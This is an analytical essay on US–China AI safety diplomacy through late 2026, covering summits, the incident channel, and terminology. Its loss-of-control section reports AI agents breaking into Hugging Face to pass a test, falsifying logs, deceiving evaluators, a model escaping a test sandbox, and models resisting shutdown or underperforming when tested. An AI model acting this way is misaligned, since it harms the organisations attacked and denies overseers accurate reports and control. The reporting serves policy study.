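# Shared US–China interests in AI safety: loss of control, AI-enabled bioweapons and political stability

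## What would it mean for the United States and China to share an interest in AI safety?

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and together account for most of the world's progress in the field, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Each government treats the technology as central to its rivalry with the other, but officials on both sides also say that some AI dangers would hurt both countries. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and open a direct line for reporting AI incidents. On 19 November China's president, Xi Jinping, told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US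 relations* (2026).

Three dangers matter most here: AI systems that escape human control, biological weapons that terrorists or criminals make with AI's help, and AI's threat to political stability at home, which Beijing understands largely as a threat to Communist Party rule. A "shared interest" in avoiding these dangers can describe several quite different situations, and what the American and Chinese governments could usefully agree on depends on which situation they are in.

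### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The leading American developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to their frontier models but keep the trained parameters private. Chinese companies more often release open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run or modify the model. After releasing such a model, the developer cannot withdraw it or enforce its safeguards.

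Loss of control means a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. In July 2026, nearly 700 software agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA's account of Reuters reports. The incident fits the first part of the definition, but it fits the second less well because OpenAI could still pause its training runs and add safeguards. Chinese usage is looser. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, records no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. It gives two general senses: a machine stops following its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to manage the machine.

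A rogue actor is a terrorist group, criminal group or individual acting without a state's backing. Biological uplift is how much an AI model raises such an actor's chance of completing harmful biological work. Suppose 10 in 100 novices could finish a dangerous laboratory procedure unaided, and 15 in 100 could with a model's help. The uplift would be five percentage points, and a government would still have to decide whether that is a large increase.

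### Who handles AI risk in each government

Neither government has a single body in charge of AI risk policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" on both sides, where the people who know how to test frontier models are mostly not the people with the power to order anything. The clearest American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. It has more experience of testing frontier models than any other part of the federal government, but developers work with it voluntarily and it cannot stop a release.

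In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", named with Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) points out that it is unclear what the appointment will change, since Congress has passed no broad AI law for him to apply. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal government's role.

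China has a strong regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which requires developers to register and test their models, but for most of its time regulating AI it tested for political content. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, while those with power often have little experience of dealing with foreigners. The China AI Safety and Development Association, created in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It is a network of existing institutions, and Sheehan finds it unclear whether it has any power beyond theirs.

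| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological risks | CAC and the standards body under it, TC260 |
| Binding rules | No broad federal law; some state laws, including California's | CAC, with other ministries as co-signatories |
| Cyber threats and intelligence | National Security Agency; Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministry of State Security |
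| Coordination across government | Super Intelligence Force, since October 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, in a role that Beijing has not made public |
| Talks with the other side | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart on economic issues; the Foreign Ministry's arms control department for AI diplomacy |

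### Common, parallel and opposed

If an event that harms China would also harm the United States, the two countries face a common danger. If it would not affect the United States, but the United States risks a similar harm of its own, the danger is parallel. If the United States would benefit from the event, the two countries have opposed interests. The same distinctions apply to events that harm the United States.

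The United States and China share an interest in AI safety when they face a common danger and each gains from the other's precautions, even if it dislikes everything else about the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American AI did this to a hospital in Shanghai, patients there would suffer first, but officials in Beijing would not know at once that it was an accident, and they might retaliate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. Washington therefore has its own reasons to want to prevent such an accident.

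Emotional dependence on companion chatbots is a parallel danger. Chinese regulators have strict rules for these products, and American parents worry about them too, but a teenager's attachment to a chatbot in Chengdu does not harm anyone in Ohio. Each government can adopt the other's remedies without needing any commitment from it.

The two countries' interests conflict most plainly over the technological lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump told reporters after the September summit, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If an American company shelved its best model for a year over a safety problem, its Chinese competitors would gain a year. Shortly before the September talks, Chinese state television similarly asked Washington to separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", in a post translated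 in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). That distinction is difficult to draw because either government can see the other's safety request as an attempt to gain a competitive advantage. Even when both countries face the same danger, they can have opposed interests in the remedy. Slower development might make both safer but still set the leader back more than the follower, which is one cause of the race between them.

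Loss of control looks like a danger to both countries, since computer networks cross borders. But it gives them a shared interest only if a failure in one country would reach the other and both governments believe it would. Analysts at the Center for American Progress suspect that Chinese leaders trust their own laboratories and fear a rushed American release. If the analysts are right, Beijing will be more interested in American precautions than in Chinese ones.

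Bioweapons held by rogue actors also look like a common danger, at least if the disease is contagious. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so an anthrax attack in one country would be closer to a parallel danger. It is also unclear whether both governments think AI helps attackers enough to justify restricting their own companies.

Political stability is the hardest of the three concerns to classify, because it may combine several fears that the two countries share to different degrees. Mass job losses or faked videos could unsettle each society separately. A runaway AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten Party rule and much else, and Washington would fear it too. But a chatbot that gives Chinese users a frank account of Taiwan's democratisation would harm the Party without harming the United States, and some Americans would welcome it.

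### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers usually distinguish safety, the absence of accidents, from security, protection against attack or subversion. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either, depending on context, so translators have to choose. In Global Times' English account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi spoke of guarding against AI's "safety risks", while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as writing "security risks". An American reader would probably associate the first phrase with malfunctioning machines and the second with hackers and spies.

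In official Chinese usage, *anquan* also covers "political security", the Party's term for the security of its own leadership and the socialist system. This breadth matters for how foreigners read Chinese promises. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed an *anquan* pledge whose English version used the phrase "AI safety and security". Scott Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, saw the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus with Western developers on preventing catastrophes.

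China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes a fairly strong case against that reading. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to a set of national *anquan* standards issued three months later. The standards require developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions and update the set at least once a month. Violations of "core socialist values" come first in the list of 31 risks. A set of sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped to write treats Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Still, the list mixes political risks with other kinds. An earlier Chinese standard of this kind, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as well as instructions for answering questions about China's political system.

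*Anquan*, then, is more than a polite word for censorship. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in its own English translation. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, gives a more direct translation, an AI safety "supervision and regulation system", which sounds much firmer. The clause follows food and drug safety and biosafety in a passage on disasters and public emergencies, while AI-generated content appears in a separate section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, though he could not tell which ones.

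China's later AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC released in September 2025, includes both meanings. It covers politically sensitive content, terrorists who acquire weapons knowledge, and loss of human control. But Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework is not binding and that political content has driven China's binding rules so far.

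American vocabulary has changed too. In June 2025, the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. Its tasks now include looking for backdoors (hidden means of access) in foreign models, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. An American official who speaks of AI "security" may be thinking of a backdoor in a Chinese model, while a Chinese official who says *anquan* may be thinking of an American model's answers about Taiwan. Both could sign the same sentence about AI security while seeing the other's country as the threat.

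### Agreeing on a risk, a standard or a limit

Two governments that mean the same thing by AI safety can still commit to a little or a lot. The weakest commitment is to agree that a risk exists. At a British summit in 2023, the United States, China and 27 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. The declaration placed no new requirements on them.

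Much of the evidence for common ground is of this kind. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents line by line, in the original languages, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The result is useful, but the team collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump rescinded the Biden executive order that supplied much of the American material. The team also measured how similar the concerns in the documents were, not what either government would do about them.

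Agreeing on a standard means agreeing on how to measure a danger and what result counts as too dangerous. The two countries might adopt the same test for biological uplift and the same threshold. The planned line for AI incidents also needs a standard, because someone has to decide what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, listed a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as candidates. In early November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Such an exchange would require less agreement than a standard, since each side can study the other's methods and keep its own.

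A limit is a promise not to do something. For example, in 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike statements of concern, limits raise the question of how each side would know that the other was keeping its word. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

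How much the two governments need to agree on depends partly on the danger. If the danger is parallel, they lose little by agreeing only on a standard, or by signing nothing, because each can regulate its own companies. A common danger gives each government a reason to want a limit on the other, though not always to accept one itself. Even so, they can act on a common danger without an agreement. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does. He uses "parallel" to describe the countries' actions, while the catastrophes he has in mind could spill across borders.

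## What have the two governments agreed so far?

Most of the agreements between the US and China on AI are promises to keep talking. The only clear limit they have put in writing is from November 2024, when both governments said that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen two years later to keep humans involved in military decisions generally, but no written statement from that meeting includes this promise.

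### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks when they met in California the previous November. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and Foreign Ministry officials led the Chinese one. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegates protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, which include export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Each side published its own short account of the meeting. They held no second round before Biden left office.

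On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima during the yearly summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Both governments reported afterwards that the presidents had affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The presidents also called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI but did not explain what that would require.

The nuclear statement required no change in US policy, since the Pentagon had already adopted a stricter policy in 2022. That policy requires a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. If a president ordered a launch because an AI system had misread satellite data and reported incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision, as the statement requires. The two governments also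 did not say how either could check that the other was complying. Still, China had not made this promise publicly before.

### Beijing and New York, 2026

Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". What that meant in practice is unclear. The bodies the two leaders created in Beijing, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, were for commerce. That month, Bessent proposed that the two countries work together to keep advanced models away from rogue actors, but they did not set up an AI dialogue until September.

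The leaders agreed to describe the relationship they wanted as "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing visit. The American version in September added "respect" to fairness and reciprocity. Chinese officials have since presented the AI dialogue as one part of building this relationship, so Beijing sees it partly as a way to steady relations with Washington, whatever it achieves on AI.

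The dialogue began inside a trade negotiation. On 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Washington, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held talks at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters that they had focused on trade and AI and would meet again, but gave no details, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). A report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, carried in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers trade until its last sentence, which mentions "dialogues on AI-related issues".

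Eight days later, the Chinese Commerce Ministry gave that conversation a more formal status. It announced that Bessent and He had agreed to establish an AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade talks, and had already held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry said the whole round of trade talks ran from 20 to 23 September in New York and Washington, and listed the AI agreement among its results. Some later news reports still called the November session the "inaugural" one, possibly because the first session was part of a trade meeting that the two governments only later named an AI dialogue.

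Putting Bessent and He in charge makes sense because they already deal with each other regularly and work directly on what their presidents want from a summit. The drawback is that they also handle every trade dispute. In a video call with Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in early November, He expressed China's serious concern about recent American trade restrictions, according to a headline listed beside 第一财经's *外交部：中美双方就两国元首互动保持着密切沟通* (2026). The two countries had extended their trade truce by only two months, and it was due to expire on 10 November. If it collapsed, He and Bessent would have to keep the AI talks going during a trade war.

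### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi's three-day visit to the United States in September was his first trip to Washington in more than a decade. The two governments described its results in separate texts. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit on 25 September, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced an eight-point consensus the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI. Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore, gives the Chinese passage in *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法*.

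| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "China-US AI dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Keeps "artificial intelligence" |

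Apart from the name, the two passages match almost clause for clause, which suggests that officials had agreed on the wording beforehand. Both commit the governments to talk again and to set up the incident channel. The governments did not use either passage to name a particular danger, define an incident, give a date by which the channel would open, or promise to test or restrict any model. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other in a notification.

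The negotiators set more precise terms for trade than for AI in the White House fact sheet. China was to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, and each country was to offer better tariff treatment for $30 billion of the other's goods. Anyone can check at the end of 2027 whether China imported that much coal, but almost any meeting in November would have satisfied the text on AI.

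Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that no one can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. These match two of the three dangers that concern both countries, loss of control and rogue actors with bioweapons, but he did not list the third, threats to political stability. His list was also an American description of a possible agenda, and the Chinese outcome text refers only to "risks and benefits". Under that wording, Beijing could raise AI-generated political content as a risk, or American chip restrictions as a lost benefit.

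ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the Chinese Foreign Ministry had announced a separate agreement, in which the countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and communicating during them. The memorandum does not appear in the detailed summary of the American fact sheet in Zaobao's *白宫发布“公平与对等”对华关系事实清单* (2026), although that summary mentions Trump's wish for arms control talks with both China and Russia. Neither government explained how military crisis communication would relate to the AI incident channel. An accidental intrusion by an AI agent that looked like a deliberate attack might fall under both.

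Analysts who welcomed the summit did so mainly because it created routine contact. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level and military talks looked like an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That is a reasonable defence of a thin text, since officials may later agree on something firmer if they do meet regularly.

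Beijing also made clear that it did not regard the new talks as a replacement for wider ones. At a Foreign Ministry briefing on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that the arrangement looked more like the American approach, limited to safety and warnings between particular countries, than like China's preference for broad multilateral rules. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not dispute this description but replied that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to talk to Washington, according to *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通* from the Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通.

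### Did Xi agree to call it "super intelligence"?

Two days before the summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the name "artificial intelligence" undersold the technology and that he hoped other countries would adopt "super intelligence" instead. After meeting Xi, he wrote on social media that the Chinese president, "like almost everyone else", had "seemed to like" the new name. The fact sheet presents this as an agreement between the two leaders to use it.

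The Foreign Ministry did not confirm any agreement. A spokesperson said that Beijing took the American position seriously and respected "their choice of the term", according to the Xinhua translation in Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the two sides could keep talking "to seek consensus" as the technology developed, which suggests that China's president had not already reached a consensus with Trump. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* is more cautious, saying that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of the conversation. Either way, the Chinese outcome text uses *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, throughout its passage on AI.

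The disagreement could matter in practice, because AI researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses humans in every field. If "SI incidents" had that meaning, the governments would have nothing to report through the channel until such a system existed. The Trump administration evidently uses the term more broadly. An executive order that Trump signed on 29 September defines "super intelligence" as whatever existing US law calls "artificial intelligence", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. That legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, so it includes far more than frontier models.

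For now, the two names refer to much the same thing, but their meanings may diverge. The order also requires Trump's science adviser to propose a new definition to Congress and assess whether it should expand or replace the existing one. Meanwhile, the order directs federal agencies to use "SI" in official correspondence and policy documents wherever the law allows, according to its text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. American and Chinese officials can avoid a quarrel by writing separate documents in their own terms, as they did in September. That would be harder with a shared form for reporting incidents, which needs one definition of what counts as an incident.

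### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Bessent described his hopes for the next meeting on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Besides the exchange on testing models before release, he expected one on keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

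Neither subject had appeared in the September passages on AI. If the Chinese side had accepted them, the agenda had become considerably more useful in six weeks, because testing before release is a specific activity that engineers can compare, while "risks and benefits" can mean nearly anything. But Bessent was describing his own expectations. He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose interests "will not always coincide".

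Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit and three days after the US Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips. According to the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control. The Global Times version attributes this call to Xi alone and includes no reply from Trump. Trump's public remarks at the summit did not clearly respond to it. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, called the technology "almost completely good", and said that some bad elements needed watching, VOA reported.

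A little later, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to Rediff, he added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

Bessent's two formulations would have different effects on, for example, a warship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles automatically because the crew could not react in time. A rule that humans be involved in *any* military decision would forbid that system unless "involved" were read generously, while a rule about *major* military actions would probably allow it. Bessent seems to have meant the narrower rule, since elsewhere in the interview he spoke of neither side launching a major military operation without human involvement, according to *ترامب وشي اتفقا على إبقاء قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي العسكري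 بيد البشر* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Even that rule would go well beyond the Lima statement, because it would cover major actions that need not involve nuclear weapons, such as a blockade or an invasion.

The sentence attributed to Xi is wider, since it applies to all AI, civilian as well as military, but vaguer, since it does not specify what a human has to do. If a commander sent out a swarm of armed drones, set the area and hours in which they could attack, and kept the power to recall them, one could fairly call the swarm "under human control" even though no human chose the individual targets. The sentence is compatible with Bessent's rule but does not imply it.

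There are reasons to take Bessent's account seriously. He described the understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip and insisted that competition over AI would not affect it. Beijing had accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons in 2024, so accepting a broader version would be consistent with its earlier position. Bessent also said the leaders had talked at length about curbing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika's *Трамп и Си обсудили ограничения на применение искусственного интеллекта в военных целях*.

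However, the only evidence for the promise is a description of a conversation by one American official, Bessent. September set a discouraging precedent, when the White House reported that Xi had agreed to a new name for AI but the Chinese Foreign Ministry's reply did not confirm this. Presidents can reach a real understanding in conversation, but Chinese commanders follow written instructions in Chinese, and no such text has been made public to compare with Bessent's account.

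Even a written version would need more detail to change how either military behaves. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He argued that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve a strike is formally involved in the decision, but may not have time to judge whether the recommendation is sound. Liao also thinks analysts have yet to work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war. Such scenarios would help negotiators decide where human judgement matters most.

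### Did the dialogue meet in November?

It is unclear whether the promised session of the AI dialogue took place. China's Commerce Ministry had said it would happen before the end of November. In *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported that both governments had confirmed the date as the 27th. It also reported that their teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and participants.

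Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the APEC summit, and the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was uncertain, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by The Free Press Journal on 3 December. The two governments could still have held a session on 27 November, eight days after Trump and Xi met. But Xinhua had devoted a sentence to even a brief exchange on AI in September, and a session that both governments had announced in advance would normally get at least as much coverage. It is more likely that they postponed the session or held it quietly at a lower level.

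The White House could also argue that it kept to its own text. In its fact sheet, the White House promised an "exchange" by November, which the South Korean news agency Yonhap took to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If the presidents' conversation counts, the Americans met the deadline without needing talks between the two countries' testing experts. That reading fits the Chinese announcements less well, because the Commerce Ministry had described a dialogue led by He and Bessent.

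The incident channel seems to have been no further along. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. About three weeks later, at a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, urged the governments to put it into practice, starting with a common definition of an AI accident. Trump and Xi were due to have another chance to press their officials at the December G20 summit in Miami.

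## Do both governments fear losing control of AI?

An incident channel is useful only if both governments expect AI incidents that neither intended. Both have named uncontrollable software agents as a problem, and events in 2026 gave them examples. They differ more on whether an AI system could permanently escape human control. China's main AI safety framework has described that outcome since 2024. In the United States, the most prominent warnings come from people who build the systems, and the Trump administration has rejected their calls to slow down.

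### How a failure could cross a border

A malfunctioning AI agent can do more by itself than a chatbot that only answers questions, because its user has allowed it to run programs or log in to other systems. If it exceeds its instructions, the machines it can reach depend on its network connections and passwords, and the country where it started matters much less. An American company's agent could therefore enter a Chinese network even if nobody in the United States intended it to.

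Whether anyone could stop an AI agent that is out of control depends largely on where it is running. A developer can shut down an agent on its own computers. But if the agent had copied itself onto machines elsewhere, the developer would need help from the owners of those machines, who might be in a country whose government suspected an American operation. Stopping the agent could then require several governments to work together.

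A failure can also cross a border without a break-in. Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model that behaves well in short tests but sometimes gives itself extra permissions during long tasks. Thousands of American firms might be running modified copies before anyone noticed, and the Chinese company could not recall them. As Sheehan and Singer point out, the 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers a similar problem, in which defects in an open model pass to products other developers build on it.

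The damage could be physical too. Wen Yuheng, who researches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a 2026 interview with the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*) that what agents do in virtual space can now spill over into the physical world. For example, an agent that disabled a port's scheduling software would leave ships waiting outside the harbour.

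As with the hospital in Shanghai, the victim might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack, because a US intelligence operation could leave similar traces. Washington could deny responsibility, but it would also need to explain what had happened, and it might not know. If it first learned of the accident from the victim, it would find it hard to persuade the victim that no attack was intended. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the developer did not detect what its agents were doing until one of the targets began tracking the attack, according to The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*.

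Some losses of control would stay within one country. If robots in a Guangzhou warehouse blocked one another and the operator could not restart them, the United States would lose very little. The danger would be parallel, because American warehouses could have the same problem. But an AI system that nobody could stop would be a common danger, whichever country built it.

### What the 2026 cases show

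The nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a group of more than 1,200 that coordinated through a makeshift message board, according to The National Law Review. They were trying to pass a test they otherwise expected to fail, and none of them alerted a researcher. A scientific panel advising the United Nations devoted its first thematic brief to the case, describing agents deceiving evaluators, according to *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report from the local Chinese broadcaster 青州广电.

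The case shows that a large group of agents can attack a real company without being ordered to, and that their developer can be slow to find out. It is weaker evidence that AI systems could take lasting control from people, because the agents had a narrow goal and OpenAI could act against them once it knew. *AI代理越界 不能只靠企業自律*, an editorial in the Taiwanese business newspaper 經濟日報, adds that there were no reports of major damage and no evidence that models had developed a will to survive. Its greater concern is that an agent with vague or mistaken instructions could act so quickly, and on such a scale, that a small error became a systemic accident.

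Apollo Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, distinguishes three levels of increasing seriousness: "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in seems to fall near the lower end of that scale. One AI company's chief executive has warned that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. The July break-in supports part of that warning, because the faults were real, but it doesn't show what more capable agents would have done.

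The Australian case is more relevant to the question of borders, although less about it is public. Australia said that an agent from OpenAI, an American company, had breached an Australian government health data portal. Australia's reaction is a poor guide to what Beijing would do if the same agent opened Chinese health records, because Australia is an American ally and had good reason to believe that the breach was accidental. There is also no sign that the agent spread from the portal to other systems or resisted attempts to stop it.

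Chinese models can misbehave in similar ways. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that in August Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, evaded the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. This is less serious than attacking another organisation, but it makes it harder for Beijing to treat runaway agents as an American problem. Hugging Face investigated the July attack with a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

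In its preliminary report, the UN panel concluded that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control, and found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. Without such a guarantee, neither government can rely on existing science to rule out a catastrophe, though this does not mean that one is likely.

### What Chinese officials warn about

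At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", and he used nearly the same words with Trump in Shenzhen four months later. He also told the authorities in July to watch both the "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks of AI. These terms are close to the names of two risk categories in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which suggests that the regulators' thinking has influenced Xi's speeches.

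Xi did not explain in these remarks what losing control would look like, but the framework gives more detail. TC260, the standards committee under China's internet regulator, has published a new version of it every September since 2024.

| Version | What it describes | Where the passage appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | AI gathers outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control | Last item in the list of risks, under ethics |
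| 2.0 (2025) | Before taking these steps, AI makes a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence | A new group of "derivative" risks to society |
| 3.0 (2026) | Models deceive evaluators, hide their abilities, refuse instructions and break out of test environments | Risks within the models themselves |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers loss of control in one sentence about the future, after an item on how AI might change people's views on employment, fertility and education. Version 2.0 makes preventing loss of control one of its main principles and proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, China Daily).

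TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) relies more on recent events. One box cites industry reports of models that kept working after being ordered to shut down, and of models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also mentions a model that broke into a real outside system to improve its test score. The box doesn't name a company, but this last example closely resembles the Hugging Face case. A later passage discusses agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task, which in serious cases could cause widespread disruption without warning.

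Version 3.0 also covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones. In the preface, the drafters write that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress in this way, and they call for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of that progress will exceed people's ability to foresee and control them. American developers have expressed a similar worry, that faults in one generation of models could grow worse in the next if AI systems do the building.

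This text is limited evidence of what Beijing fears. The framework is guidance, and its section on principles describes innovation in AI as the "first priority". It also lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk, which helps China's case in its technology dispute with Washington. Version 3.0 came out with an English translation ten days before Xi's summit with Trump, so Beijing may have wanted foreigners to read it.

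The domestic purpose was probably more important. Officials released version 3.0 at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer had concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, partly because it appeared at the same event rather than at the United Nations a week later. They also noted that the first version had led to work on technical standards within months.

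Chinese regulators have begun to act on the problem too. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, according to The Standard's version of the Reuters article. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The policy and Wang's warning both cover agents that stop following instructions during ordinary work or testing, a much narrower problem than an AI that competes with humanity for power.

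### What Chinese researchers test

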